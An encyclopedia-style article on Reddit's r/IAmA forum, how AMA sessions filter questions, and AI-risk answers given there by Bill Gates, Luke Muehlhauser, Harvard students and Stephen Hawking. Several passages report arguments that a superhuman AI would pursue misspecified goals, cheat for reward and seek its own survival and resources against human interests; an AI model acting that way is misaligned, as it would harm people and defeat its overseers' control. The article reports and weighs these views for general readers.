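# r/IAmA, Reddit's Ask Me Anything forum, and its sessions on AI progress and risk

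## How r/IAmA works and how it grew

r/IAmA is a forum on the website Reddit where one person says who they are and answers questions from anyone who cares to ask. The name is short for "I am a …", and the sentence goes on "ask me anything", which gave the sessions their abbreviation, AMA. Reddit consists of a great many such forums. Each has its own subject and a name with the prefix r/, and users call it a subreddit. Unpaid users, the moderators, set a subreddit's rules and enforce them.

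Most r/IAmA hosts have had no connection to artificial intelligence (AI). Readers interested in AI will probably come across the forum because of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote there in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. News outlets around the world repeated his answer. Researchers and authors concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, have also taken questions on Reddit, though not always on r/IAmA. How much readers can learn about a person's views from such an answer depends partly on how a session works, because questions go through a lot of sorting before any of them gets a reply.

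### A session, step by step

Anyone with a Reddit account may host. According to the *Reddit IAMA Guide*, a handbook r/IAmA's moderators wrote in 2015, a host can start a session unannounced or schedule it with the moderators, who then list it on a public calendar. The announcement is an ordinary text post whose title completes the phrase "I am a …". The moderators ask hosts to post it no more than 15 to 30 minutes before they begin answering, because newer posts would push an earlier announcement out of view before the answers start.

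Users vote on announcements, so a title has to catch their attention quickly, which favours famous names and odd stories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reddit rises as Web's best conversation* mentions two old favourites: someone who saved a girl from drowning and was then sued by her, and a juror who hung a jury and learned two months later that the accused was innocent. Scientists without fame or an odd story have a harder time. Nathan Allen, a chemist who organised a separate series of sessions for scientists, complained in December 2014 that scientists on r/IAmA had to compete with actors promoting films, musicians and television personalities.

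The host must also prove their identity. They can use a photograph of themselves holding a sign with their name and the date, or a message from a verified Twitter account, and the moderators will review more private evidence in confidence. This proof keeps out impostors, but it does not show what the host knows, and sometimes it does not fully establish identity. *10 of the best business-related Reddit AMAs* (Geier, 2014) reported that Cameron Winklevoss, an investor with a twin brother, acknowledged in his 2014 session that readers could not be sure he was not his brother. A photograph also does not show who is typing. The moderators allow a publicist to type for a client if the introduction says so and the words are the client's own.

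Users post questions as comments beneath the announcement, and replies appear indented beneath the comment they answer. *A Study of Question Effectiveness Using Reddit "Ask Me Anything" Threads* (Arumae, Qi and Liu, 2018) covers 67,723 threads, nearly every one posted to r/IAmA from May 2009 to April 2016. The average thread had 248 posts, and the largest had more than 20,000, too many for a host to read in an afternoon. The moderators remove harassment, though Allen thinks they remove too little, and leave the rest of the sorting to votes.

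Any registered user can vote a comment up or down. A comment's score, in points, is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the points a user earns from posts and comments count towards the account's total, called karma. Comments with high scores rise to the top of the page, so voters decide which questions the host sees first. Popular questions can be serious or silly. In 2012, President Barack Obama left two of his session's most popular questions unanswered. One was about retired congressmen who become lobbyists, and the other asked whether he would rather be attacked by one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses.

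Hosts don't have to answer any question. *Want Answers?* (Danish, Dahiya and Talukdar, 2015) examined the 50 most upvoted sessions in each of four professions, 118,216 questions in all, and found that hosts had answered about 10 percent. Authors answered 18 percent and actors 5 percent. Politicians answered almost a third of the questions in a group about campaign money, but only 2 percent of those in a group about wages, taxes and jobs. The paper also tested how well different features predicted whether a question would be answered, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Timing alone scored 0.65 and originality 0.66, with early and unrepeated questions doing best. Length scored 0.51 and politeness 0.52, barely better than chance.

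Arumae and colleagues report a higher answer rate, about 26 percent of 420,219 one-sentence questions. But that figure is an average of eight yearly rates, so the few hundred questions from 2009 count as much as the 110,000 from 2013. If every question counts equally, the rate in their table is about 21 percent. The yearly rate fell from 45 percent in 2009 to about 20 percent from 2012 onwards, as the crowds grew.

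Arumae and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could guess which questions a host would answer. They took 300 pairs of questions posted close together in the same thread, where the host had answered one and skipped the other. Five paid readers judged each pair, and the majority's pick matched the host's in 55 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers suspect that hosts favoured questions that let them promote their own opinions, which the audience may not have cared about, but ordinary differences of taste would produce the same mismatch. Either way, the answered questions are not necessarily a fair sample of what the audience wanted to know, and a host may have skipped a subject, including AI, only because the question came late.

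After a host answers a question, anyone may post a follow-up beneath the answer, but the host does not always reply. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing immediate public coronavirus (COVID-19) concerns through social media*, studied a two-hour session that two emergency physicians held on another subreddit, r/Coronavirus, on 11 March 2020. The physicians answered opening questions but left most follow-ups unanswered, so the back-and-forth took place among the participants. This was a single session at the start of a pandemic, but hosts on r/IAmA have a similar reason to skip follow-ups, because with thousands of questions unread, answering a new one usually looks like a better use of their time than returning to an old one. Hosts usually agree to two hours, and some of the most popular return a day later to answer follow-ups, but short answers still commonly go unexplained.

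Users also vote on answers, and unpopular ones drop out of sight. When Emmett Shear, head of the video-streaming company Twitch, took questions in 2014, users downvoted many of his answers so heavily that they barely showed in the main conversation.

The last round of selection happens off Reddit, when journalists pick a line or two from a long thread. Geier's list for the magazine *Fortune* reduces the session of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, to the other names he had considered for the Web and a remark about its future. Journalists readily repeat a famous person's statement, but they are much less likely to include the qualifications that person gave in later replies.

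### What an AMA resembles, and what it does not

Arumae and colleagues liken a session to an online press conference. In both, many people compete for one person's attention. At a press conference, though, the host's staff usually decide who comes in, whereas anyone can ask a question on r/IAmA, generally under a pseudonym. A reporter who gets an evasive reply can say so in front of the others. On r/IAmA, a question that the host ignores stays on the page with its score, so later readers can see that it went unanswered.

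A radio call-in show also lets the public ask questions, but a producer chooses the callers, who speak one at a time and are still on the line when the guest finishes answering. r/IAmA is more similar to features on other websites. In 1999, the technology site Slashdot began interviewing guests with questions from its readers. It sent each guest only ten, few enough to answer them all. On the forums of the humour site Something Awful, ordinary people invited questions about their lives in "Ask/Tell" threads without having to prove anything. r/IAmA set no limit on the number of questions and required hosts to provide proof. The phrase "ask me anything" is older still, and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, traces it to a 1990s chatroom on the online service AOL, where the questions were mainly sexual.

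### From ordinary people to presidents

Ask Me Anything sessions first appeared on Ask Reddit, a general question forum, according to Silverman and Boylan's *The story of Reddit's 'Ask Me Anything'*. r/IAmA opened on 27 May 2009 and had nearly 800 subscribers within three days. Its first hosts included a resident of Norway and a man who had survived testicular cancer.

Erik Martin, an early employee who became Reddit's general manager, recalled in Know Your Meme's *Longtime Reddit GM, Erik Martin, Discusses Managing "The Front Page"* (2020) that celebrities were hard to recruit at first. Few would spend an afternoon learning to navigate threaded comments. Reddit therefore filmed guests answering the ten most popular questions from its users, which took each guest half an hour, and published the videos. Martin filmed the linguist Noam Chomsky, among others. As Reddit grew, celebrities began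 to join the written sessions with little or no prompting.

Some guests came mainly to promote their work. On 3 February 2012 the actor Woody Harrelson announced a session to go with his new film, *Rampart*, though someone from the studio probably wrote the announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Reddit* (2012). Harrelson had 30 minutes between other interviews. Users posted more than 10,000 questions and replies, and he and his handlers answered about 15, almost always with stock information about the film. One question that users voted up repeated a lurid allegation about his private life. He denied it and asked everyone to "focus on the film", which immediately annoyed users, according to The A.V. Club's *Woody Harrelson lets the Internet ask him anything*. Three years later, the moderators' guide still listed the session as an example of what to avoid.

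In other sessions, Reddit users accepted self-promotion and refusals to answer. Ken Jennings, a record-breaking champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took questions in 2011 and within a week sold around 1,000 leftover copies of his books. The actor Bruce Campbell answered personal questions with "None of your business" and moved on. Chris Griesemer, a little-known voice-over artist, spent more than 15 hours on his answers and got more work than he could handle. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, told the newspaper that sales were "a byproduct" and that users got upset when they felt used. They wanted a guest who had come to talk. In *To Learn About reddit, Listen First* (2014), Victoria Taylor, who helped run AMAs for Reddit until her dismissal in July 2015, likewise advised the staff of American government agencies to appear as a named person, such as John from the agency, and never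 as the agency itself.

Obama's session on 29 August 2012, during his re-election campaign, was the forum's largest test. Most famous hosts scheduled their sessions well in advance, but his appeared without warning (Ciotti, 2012). Martin, who knew beforehand, had been terrified that the news would leak and give people time to plan mischief. At the peak, 198,000 visitors were active at once, and the session's page received almost three million views that day, according to Nextgov's *President Obama's Reddit AMA* (2012). Reddit had added 30 servers in preparation, but the site still crashed and the staff added 30 more, The Daily Dot reported. Visitors to r/IAmA rose from about 556,000 the day before to 1.63 million, according to The Next Web (2012).

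Obama stayed for half an hour, no longer than Harrelson, and gave ten answers in a thread that drew almost 23,000 comments and questions. Some readers were disappointed. But his answers covered space exploration, the decision to send more troops to Afghanistan and his favourite basketball player, and people make allowances for a sitting president.

As its guests changed, r/IAmA came to host fewer sessions with far bigger crowds. In data from Arumae and colleagues, the number of threads peaks at 21,381 in 2011 and drops to 4,054 in 2015, while the average thread grows from 94 posts to 339. Membership climbed throughout. Eördögh, in *Woody Harrelson tanks on Reddit*, put it at about a million in February 2012. It had passed 2.5 million by January 2013 and passed 9 million in 2015. A copy of the forum's front page from late October 2024 or after shows 22,529,370 subscribers.

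These totals somewhat overstate interest in the forum. For years r/IAmA was a default subreddit, which meant that Reddit subscribed new accounts to it automatically and showed its posts on the front page to everyone who had not chosen their own list of subreddits. Reddit ended this system in May 2017. Many of the 22.5 million subscribers may never have opened a session.

### Not every Reddit AMA is on r/IAmA

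Any subreddit can hold an AMA, and many do. This causes confusion because headlines usually say only that someone answered questions "on Reddit". Similar forum names add to the confusion. *C-QUERI* (2025), which presents a dataset of exchanges in the US Congress, used 60,756 questions from r/AMA, a separate and less selective forum. It calls that forum "AskMeAnything", while Arumae and colleagues use nearly the same name for r/IAmA.

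Each forum has its own moderators and rules. On election day in 2012, Obama posted on r/politics to remind people to vote, and the moderators removed the post for breaking a rule. They restored it after Martin politely asked them to reconsider.

r/science was the most important alternative for scientists, and Allen's series ran there from January 2014 to May 2018. Its moderators created the host's account, posted and promoted the session, and allowed no more than one a day. More than 600 moderators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in a science, policed the comments. They also checked that hosts were scientists, so proof on r/science was some evidence of what a host knew (Hara, Abbazio and Perkins, 2019, *An emerging form of public engagement with science*). In the six sessions the paper examined, each with roughly 200 to 250 posts, 53 percent of questions received answers, a far higher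 rate than on r/IAmA. The physicist Stephen Hawking was among the hosts. The series ended after Reddit changed the way it ranked posts and participation collapsed.

An answer about AI on r/science therefore went through a different filter from one on r/IAmA and had a different audience. A thread's web address includes the subreddit's name, so readers can tell the two apart.

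## Bill Gates on superintelligence in his Reddit sessions

On 28 January 2015 Bill Gates held his third AMA in three years. 5G Technology World reported that he had come mainly to talk about philanthropy, including a machine that turns sewage into drinking water. A user called beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether end-to-end encryption of all internet activity could protect people from it. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, and beastcoin thought that the less the machines know, the better. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* noted that Gates answered the first question and ignored the second.

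Gates answers, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He says machines will first do many of people's jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people manage it well, but a few decades later their intelligence will be strong enough to be a concern. He agrees with Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, and some others, and doesn't understand why some people are not concerned.

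Gates did not say what a superintelligent machine might do to people or why, and he gave no probability or remedy. He also skipped the half of the question about encryption, which had proposed an odd remedy and was his only invitation to discuss what anybody should do.

The same day, The Fiscal Times (2015) supplied the missing argument from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Musk had recommended on Twitter. Bostrom suggests that machines with roughly human abilities will quickly lead to machines with far greater ones, which people will find too hard to control. People may give such a machine a harmless goal but lose some of what they meant when they translate it into terms the machine can use. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, because that works better than telling jokes. Gates may well have had something like this in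 mind. He brought up Bostrom's book two months later, according to China Daily (2015), but he didn't mention the book in his answer to beastcoin.

Elsewhere in the session, Gates was optimistic about AI. One user asked what the next 30 years held for technology (The Mary Sue reproduced the question). Gates expected computers to become very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and robots to master jobs such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient (Design News (2015) quotes the passage). He described a Microsoft project called Personal Agent, which would remember everything for its user, find things again and suggest what deserved attention. He told another user that programming was still a safe career for now. If Microsoft had failed, he wrote, he would probably be an AI researcher (The Week's *Bill Gates* includes the remark). These answers are consistent with his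 reply to beastcoin, in which he expected AI to bring benefits first and danger decades later.

### What he had told Steven Levy

Gates had given a fuller answer a week earlier, when the technology journalist Steven Levy asked whether he thought AI threatened society or even human survival. *Bill Gates*, a discussion on the website GreaterWrong, quotes his reply of 21 January at length. Gates described two threats. The first was that AI might replace workers fast enough to disrupt employment policy and the creation of new jobs, including those that give people a sense of purpose. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years, but thought it could be one within 20 or 30. The longer-term threat was "so-called strong AI", which would control resources and have goals that conflicted with human ones. He thought both threats deserved study, but he was certainly not among those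 who wanted to stop AI or slow it down.

Gates gave Levy's readers a brief mechanism and a clear limit on what he thought should follow from it, but he gave Reddit's readers neither. He still told Levy that he was in the camp of Musk and the computer scientist Bill Joy, as opposed to what he called the Google camp. One participant in the GreaterWrong discussion found this strange, because Joy had argued in 2000 for halting research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The members of Gates's camp evidently shared a worry but disagreed about what to do. On Reddit he again named Musk as an ally but left out his reservation about slowing down, and a reader who saw only that answer could easily have taken him for an opponent of AI research.

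### How the answer spread

Many outlets printed Gates's short answer in full, and most of the distortion was in the headlines. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) stayed close to his last sentence. The Week's headline, "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans", turned a concern about machines decades away into a statement about AI in general. Silicon UK's *Bill Gates* had him say in the first person that he was "a bit nervous about AI", words that do not appear in the answer. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* described Gates as more measured than Stephen Hawking, which readers would not have guessed from the title. In Australia, The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) began with "super robots" that could threaten mankind, although Gates's answer does not mention robots.

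Later retellings were less accurate. Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans*, which reported on remarks he made that March, quoted the Reddit answer as "super concerned about artificial intelligence", so that "super" described the concern instead of the intelligence. The full headline also put machines outsmarting people before machines taking their jobs, the reverse of the order Gates gave. Retellings were most likely to omit his timetable and his hopes for the first phase, and without them the answer reads as a warning about whatever AI the reader knows.

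### The objection from AI researchers

Within days, the magazine Popular Science published a hostile response, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer had interviewed people who built learning machines, including Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They were not worried that superintelligence would arrive without their noticing. One person quoted in the article said that even a machine as intelligent as a mouse was far in the future. Vicarious, an AI start-up that Musk had invested in to keep an eye on the field, was doing nothing about superintelligence. The writer also used LeCun's distinction between intelligence and autonomy. A search algorithm is faster than any human, but it will never suddenly acquire a code of ethics and start disapproving of its users. The writer asked why "random,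 unsupported comments" from Gates should persuade anyone to worry about superintelligence if the people who know the systems best give it a low priority.

Eric Horvitz, a senior member of Microsoft's research division, also seemed to contradict Gates. A few days before the session, Horvitz had said that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI. The Week exaggerated this, reporting that he believed AI posed no great risks.

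Popular Science was right that Gates had offered no support for his view. But the researchers' replies were mostly about timing, as the writer acknowledged, and Gates had put the danger decades away. Someone can believe that AI in 2015 was nowhere near as intelligent as a mouse and still want work on the problem to start early, especially if it will be slow. The distinction between intelligence and autonomy also does not answer Bostrom's example. His machine paralyses faces because people gave it a badly stated goal and it has the means to pursue it, not because it has developed a will of its own. A search algorithm lacks those means, so the disagreement is over whether people will build machines that have them.

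Horvitz was closer to Gates than the reports suggested, because both thought the question worth studying even though they expected different outcomes. Horvitz expected people to keep control because they would be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use, which assumes that somebody does the work. In the remarks Business Insider reported in March, Gates credited both Musk and Horvitz with giving money to efforts that might show how to avoid the problem.

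### Reach and persuasion

*Bill Gates's 'Ask Me Anything'* (2015), a press report copied to a blog, counted more than 5,000 questions and comments and about 30 answers in the session, and said the crowd had overloaded Reddit's servers at least twice. 5G Technology World reported 14,569 comments. The figures probably differ because the reporters counted at different times, as people keep commenting after a host leaves.

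These numbers cover the whole session, including the questions about drinking water and the Super Bowl, not just the superintelligence answer. They count people who wrote something, not the much larger number who only read. Such a crowd was not unusual for Gates, whose 2013 session drew more than 10,000 comments, according to KFF's *Bill Gates Answers Questions On Global Health, Other Issues*. Press coverage is better evidence of how widely the superintelligence answer spread, because newspapers and websites in the United States, Britain and Australia picked it out of about 30 answers. It also became college reading in *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*, a page on a college website that takes the text from a BBC report and sets it beside villains from *Terminator 2* and an Avengers film.

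Counts of comments and articles don't show whether Gates's answer changed anyone's mind. To find out, a researcher would need to know what people thought before and after reading it, and to separate his influence from that of Musk and Hawking. In October 2014, Musk had said AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Hawking told the BBC soon afterwards that full AI could end the human race, and in January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on AI's possible harms. If the public grew more worried that winter, Gates's five-sentence answer came late and was only a small part of what people had heard.

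The recorded reactions are mostly from people who had already made up their minds. The Popular Science writer read the answer and held firmly to an existing view. Many participants on GreaterWrong took the risk seriously before Gates spoke. The Levy interview reassured one of them because Gates was very rich and had a record of spending money on problems he cared about. Another replied that if AI was eleventh on Gates's list of threats, the first ten might keep him too busy to act on it.

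### The later sessions

Gates returned for a fourth AMA on 8 March 2016. A user mentioned that Musk, Hawking and others wanted to regulate AI before it was too late, and asked for his position and whether people might one day lose control of their own designs. Gates (2016) replied that he had seen no concrete proposal for how to regulate AI, though he thought the idea worth discussing. He was concerned that a few people might control a platform with "extreme intelligence", which would threaten others "in terms of power and eventually control". He presented this as a view he shared with Musk and Hawking, but the danger he had described to Levy came from an AI's own goals, not from its owners. He did not say directly whether people could lose control of the machines themselves.

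*Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016), written for the World Economic Forum, reported in its headline that Gates agreed with Musk and Hawking but, like earlier coverage, left out his qualification. Fortune (2016) listed the session among the best AMAs because Gates had joined a "growing chorus" of worried visionaries, though he had joined it more than a year earlier.

The next session, on 27 February 2017, lasted five hours, according to SmartCompany. Asked which advance he most wanted to see in his lifetime, Gates said the big milestone would be computers that read and understand information as people do. He explained that computers could not yet represent knowledge well enough to read a textbook and pass a test on it. The World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017) took this as a sign of how far AI still had to go, despite the billions technology companies were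 investing in it. Gates's answer concerns only capability, and it is useful mainly because it names something that anyone could later check.

Gates held his eleventh session in January 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language. He answered questions for more than an hour, GeekWire reported, and in reply to one about new technology he wrote, "A.I. is the big one." According to Fortune (2023), helping to shape advances in AI came fourth among the things he looked forward to that year, after becoming a grandfather, being a good friend and father, and making progress on health and climate.

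### From the Reddit answers to the essay of 2026

For a while Gates's public statements became calmer than his 2015 answer. In a March 2023 essay he wrote that AI might run out of control, but that this problem was no more urgent than before the latest breakthroughs. The next month he rejected a Musk-backed plan to pause the development of advanced AI (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). That July he wrote on his blog that the future was neither as grim as some people thought nor as rosy as others did (Henshall, 2023, *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*). BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes a review on his site of the book *The Coming Wave*, in which he still listed the difficulty of keeping AI aligned with human interests as a risk, alongside economic disruption and misuse.

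By the summer of 2025, the pace of AI surprised even Gates, and he thought experts could not tell whether it would replace human workers in one year or ten (Coacci (2025), *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’*). In his January 2026 annual letter, he put "no upper limit" on how intelligent AI would become, GeekWire reported. The letter's two main risks were job losses and misuse by bad actors, especially for bioterrorism, according to Pringle (2026). He had already raised bioterrorism as a worry in his 2016 AMA, but did not yet connect it with AI.

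On 26 August 2026 Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his site, and this time he discussed remedies at length. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) called it strikingly sober for one of technology's leading optimists. Most of the essay concerns jobs, misuse by criminals and governments, and harm to children and human relationships. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, Gates writes that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes a stronger passage, warning that more powerful models could act against people's interests and that "we could lose control".

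Gates also changed his mind about slowing AI down, which he had told Levy in 2015 he was against. In the essay he says he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he doesn't expect one because the economic and geopolitical pressures are too strong. He instead proposes taxing robots and the use of AI, reserving some jobs for humans, and creating new national and international institutions. The international body would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, as he explains in the extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026).

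In 2016 Gates had seen no concrete proposal for regulation, but ten years later he offered his own, telling GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, including free models. In an interview published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said, "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports criticism of his remedies. Gates admits that he does not yet know who would decide which jobs to reserve or how to stop companies from cheating.

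Some of his forecasts on Reddit have held up well. Computers became very good at vision, speech and translation within about the ten years he had allowed. Language models can now read textbooks and pass tests on them, which was his 2017 milestone, though he told GeekWire that he "did not expect that a statistical machine would essentially learn to read". Robots have progressed more slowly than he predicted. In 2016 he gave them ten years to match human vision and manipulation, but in the 2026 essay he expects them only to begin competing with people at some physical tasks by the end of the decade.

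Gates was less accurate about the order of events. In 2015 he expected machines to take jobs decades before people should fear them. In 2026 he said that AI had so far had only a modest effect on office jobs, mostly among young workers, but that he already saw the lack of control he had expected "many years from now". Programming, considered a safe career in 2015, is now on his list of jobs that AI may affect first, and he thinks AI writes better code than he does. The Personal Agent remains unfinished because AI agents still lack memory that carries over from one task to another.

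## AI researchers and authors answering Reddit's questions

Unlike Gates, researchers and authors who answered Reddit's questions about AI usually explained their reasoning, and users argued back. Several of the best-known sessions were held on other subreddits where many readers had come for the subject rather than the guest.

### Luke Muehlhauser on r/Futurology

In August 2012 Luke Muehlhauser held an AMA on the subreddit r/Futurology. He ran the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 to make sure smarter-than-human AI would be good for people. The session drew 2,134 comments, and Muehlhauser posted 95 responses. The crowd was friendly. The forum's header image was a picture he had put together for the cover of his e-book, and several users asked how they could work for him.

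A man in his early thirties asked for the "Vegas Odds" that he would live to see the singularity and escape death. Muehlhauser said maybe 30 percent, then warned him that he might not like it. By "singularity" he meant an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at designing AI to improve itself far beyond human ability. He expected this to go very badly by default because human wishes are hard to translate for a machine, as Bostrom's book would later argue. People want a very specific set of things out of a vast range of possible goals, so a superhuman AI will probably pursue something else and use up everybody's resources doing so. It could do this without hating anyone because, in a line he quoted, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He told another user that films like *The Terminator* mislead people, since a film in which humanity loses at once would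 be boring.

A horrified reader asked whether people shouldn't steer away from such a machine. Muehlhauser agreed and said that safety research had to outpace research on making AI more capable. He said fewer than five people were then working full-time on serious technical research into "Friendly AI", his institute's term for AI that reliably serves human interests, and fewer than ten if part-time researchers were included.

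He thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive around 2060, provided that no other catastrophe came first. He was only 50 percent confident that it would arrive between 2025 and 2090, and he said many AI researchers expected it sooner. When someone cited a researcher who thought general AI was possible within ten years, he replied, "Almost certainly untrue."

A user called Adito99, who had followed his work for about four years, objected to the proposed solution. Adito99 argued that human values are too complex and varied to combine into one coherent set, and that each generation builds its values anew with no final goal. Adito99 also thought that even a tiny mistake in the calculation could be disastrous, and therefore could not support any research into strong AI, preferring weak, specialised systems.

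Muehlhauser had partly anticipated this in an earlier answer, where he mentioned impossibility results in population ethics. These show that some plausible principles for weighing different people's interests cannot all hold at once. His institute hoped that an AI could work out what people would want if they had longer to think and had resolved their inconsistencies, instead of obeying Exxon Mobil, the American government or a vote of humanity in 2050. He admitted to Adito99 that the idea might be incoherent, but said nobody would know until they tried. He added that life had also looked entirely mysterious for thousands of years before science explained it.

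The comparison with life is weak because biologists had yet to find an answer that existed, whereas Adito99 doubted there was one to find. But the objection makes Muehlhauser's warning more alarming, because a powerful machine that needs a specification of human values is more dangerous if nobody can provide one. Muehlhauser answered "Good" when Adito99 refused to support strong AI research.

When asked whether the institute had approached the military for money, he warned that if the American government came to believe that $2 trillion could buy general AI within a couple of decades, it might spend the money and neglect safety to beat China.

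### Five Harvard students and a general audience

In July 2017 Anyoha, Boebinger, Riesselman and two fellow Harvard doctoral students, Kevin Sitek and William Yuan, took questions from a broader crowd on behalf of Science in the News, a student organisation that explains science to the public. The session drew 1,469 comments, and the students gave 58 responses.

The session may have been on r/IAmA, but nothing confirms it. The archived transcript doesn't include the subreddit's name, and the website that hosts it also hosts Muehlhauser's session from r/Futurology, so it isn't limited to r/IAmA sessions. SITN's own list, *Reddit AMAs*, ends in May 2015.

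The hosts introduced themselves as students of AI and cognition. Rockwell Anyoha, from a department of molecular biology, used machine learning to model animal behaviour. Adam Riesselman used it to study mutations, and Yuan was building image-recognition models for pathology. Dana Boebinger and Sitek studied how the brain processes sound. None of them named the dangers of AI as a research subject. Their proof of identity included a photograph of themselves beside the Harvard Mark I, an early computer.

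The most popular question was whether people should be concerned about the pace of AI and automation. Anyoha answered that many jobs would soon become obsolete and that society needed policies to address this. Sitek agreed and quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who called job displacement a huge problem and regarded "science fiction-ish, dystopian elements" as a distraction. Only Yuan discussed existential risk by name. He called it "a more nebulous question" and thought global warming and the politics of nuclear weapons were more pressing, but he recommended a talk instead of arguing the point himself.

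A second-year student who hoped to work in AI safety got a more technical answer. Riesselman listed five problems from an article by researchers at Google, mostly with robots as examples:

- avoiding harmful side effects, such as a delivery robot that starts attacking people
- preventing a machine from cheating to earn its reward
- getting it to do its task and set priorities without wasting time
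- letting it explore without falling into a puddle and shorting out
- making it cope with new conditions, such as carpet when it has only ever seen hardwood floors

He illustrated cheating with the "nice thought experiment" of a robot that makes paperclips. In the version told earlier on r/Futurology, an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Riesselman thought machine learning was not yet advanced enough for researchers to have met these problems, but he expected them to come. The students ranked extinction well below unemployment, but they recommended research on faults that Muehlhauser would have recognised as early forms of the problem he worked on.

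One user asked Boebinger about brain scanning and, in the same comment, asked all the hosts what they thought of Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that AI might advance very suddenly. Boebinger and Sitek discussed brain scanning through several follow-ups but did not address Bostrom's warning. Another user asked why the hosts thought AI was unlikely to take control, and whether they disagreed with the paperclip story. Sitek replied that others had at least partly covered this elsewhere in the comments, and wrote about whether AI would produce novels.

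### What the votes rewarded

Users in both sessions asked when sex robots would arrive. Muehlhauser replied that it depended on how good and how cheap they needed to be, and recommended a book. That answer scored 76 points, while his most popular one, a long answer on what superhuman AI might do and how to prevent a war with it, scored 297. The Harvard students' reply, "Depends - how good do you want the sex to be?", made nearly the same joke and scored 1,606 points.

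Only Anyoha's answer on jobs, with 1,985 points, scored higher than the joke in the Harvard session. Sitek's quotation from Ng scored 1,208 and Riesselman's five safety problems 381. Yuan's answer, the only one on existential risk by name, scored 171, less than a ninth of the joke's total. When a user asked about the pressure of studying at Harvard, Boebinger replied that her therapist had told her not to discuss it, and she did almost as well as Sitek.

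The raw scores from 2012 and 2017 are not comparable because the crowds differed in size, but the proportions within each session are informative. Anyoha also benefited from answering the top question. Even so, r/Futurology's readers ranked a long, technical answer about AI risk first, so voters do not always prefer short answers or jokes, and their preference seems to depend on why they came.

Votes were no better a guide to expertise. When a user asked the students which laws governments should pass, Anyoha first recited the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid a robot to harm people and then require it to obey them and protect itself. "Seriously speaking", he continued, there should be some regulation and perhaps an organisation to evaluate code that makes moral decisions. His answer, which ended "I'm not an expert though", scored 769 points, twice as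 many as the list of safety problems. Muehlhauser had scored 72 points for telling r/Futurology that nobody in machine ethics thought Asimov's laws would work, and that the stories were written to show how they go wrong.

### Hawking and Bryson on r/science

On 27 July 2015, Fortune (2015) announced that Stephen Hawking was accepting questions about AI. The moderators of r/science gathered them until 4 August and asked users to vote for the ones they most wanted answered, according to The Mary Sue's *Stephen Hawking’s Reddit AMA to Focus on Artificial Intelligence*. His replies came out on 8 October. Hawking was almost completely paralysed and selected about 15 words a minute from a screen. UPI (2015) reported that he had composed his answers over several weeks.

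In *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchanges on AI for the Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisory board included Hawking. In the first exchange, a teacher of AI complained that students kept bringing up *The Terminator*, when the real danger was complicated code behaving unpredictably. Hawking largely agreed: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared this to someone who floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam, without hating the ants. He told a recent graduate to distrust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would or would not arrive in their lifetime. Hawking thought making it beneficial might take decades of research, and he wanted that research to start at once.

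A biologist then challenged the assumption that an AI would compete with people. Living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce, and an AI has no such history. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could in principle have any goal. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that survival and extra resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI would probably seek both. This answers the biologist's objection, because an AI with a goal would not need an evolutionary history to have these drives. The argument still depends on people building machines that pursue goals far enough ahead to plan for their own survival. Gates and his critics at Popular Science had not settled that point either.

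Press coverage of Stephen Hawking's AMA did not always lead with his reasoning about AI. The Independent headlined its article *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*, although it noted that he had concentrated on AI.

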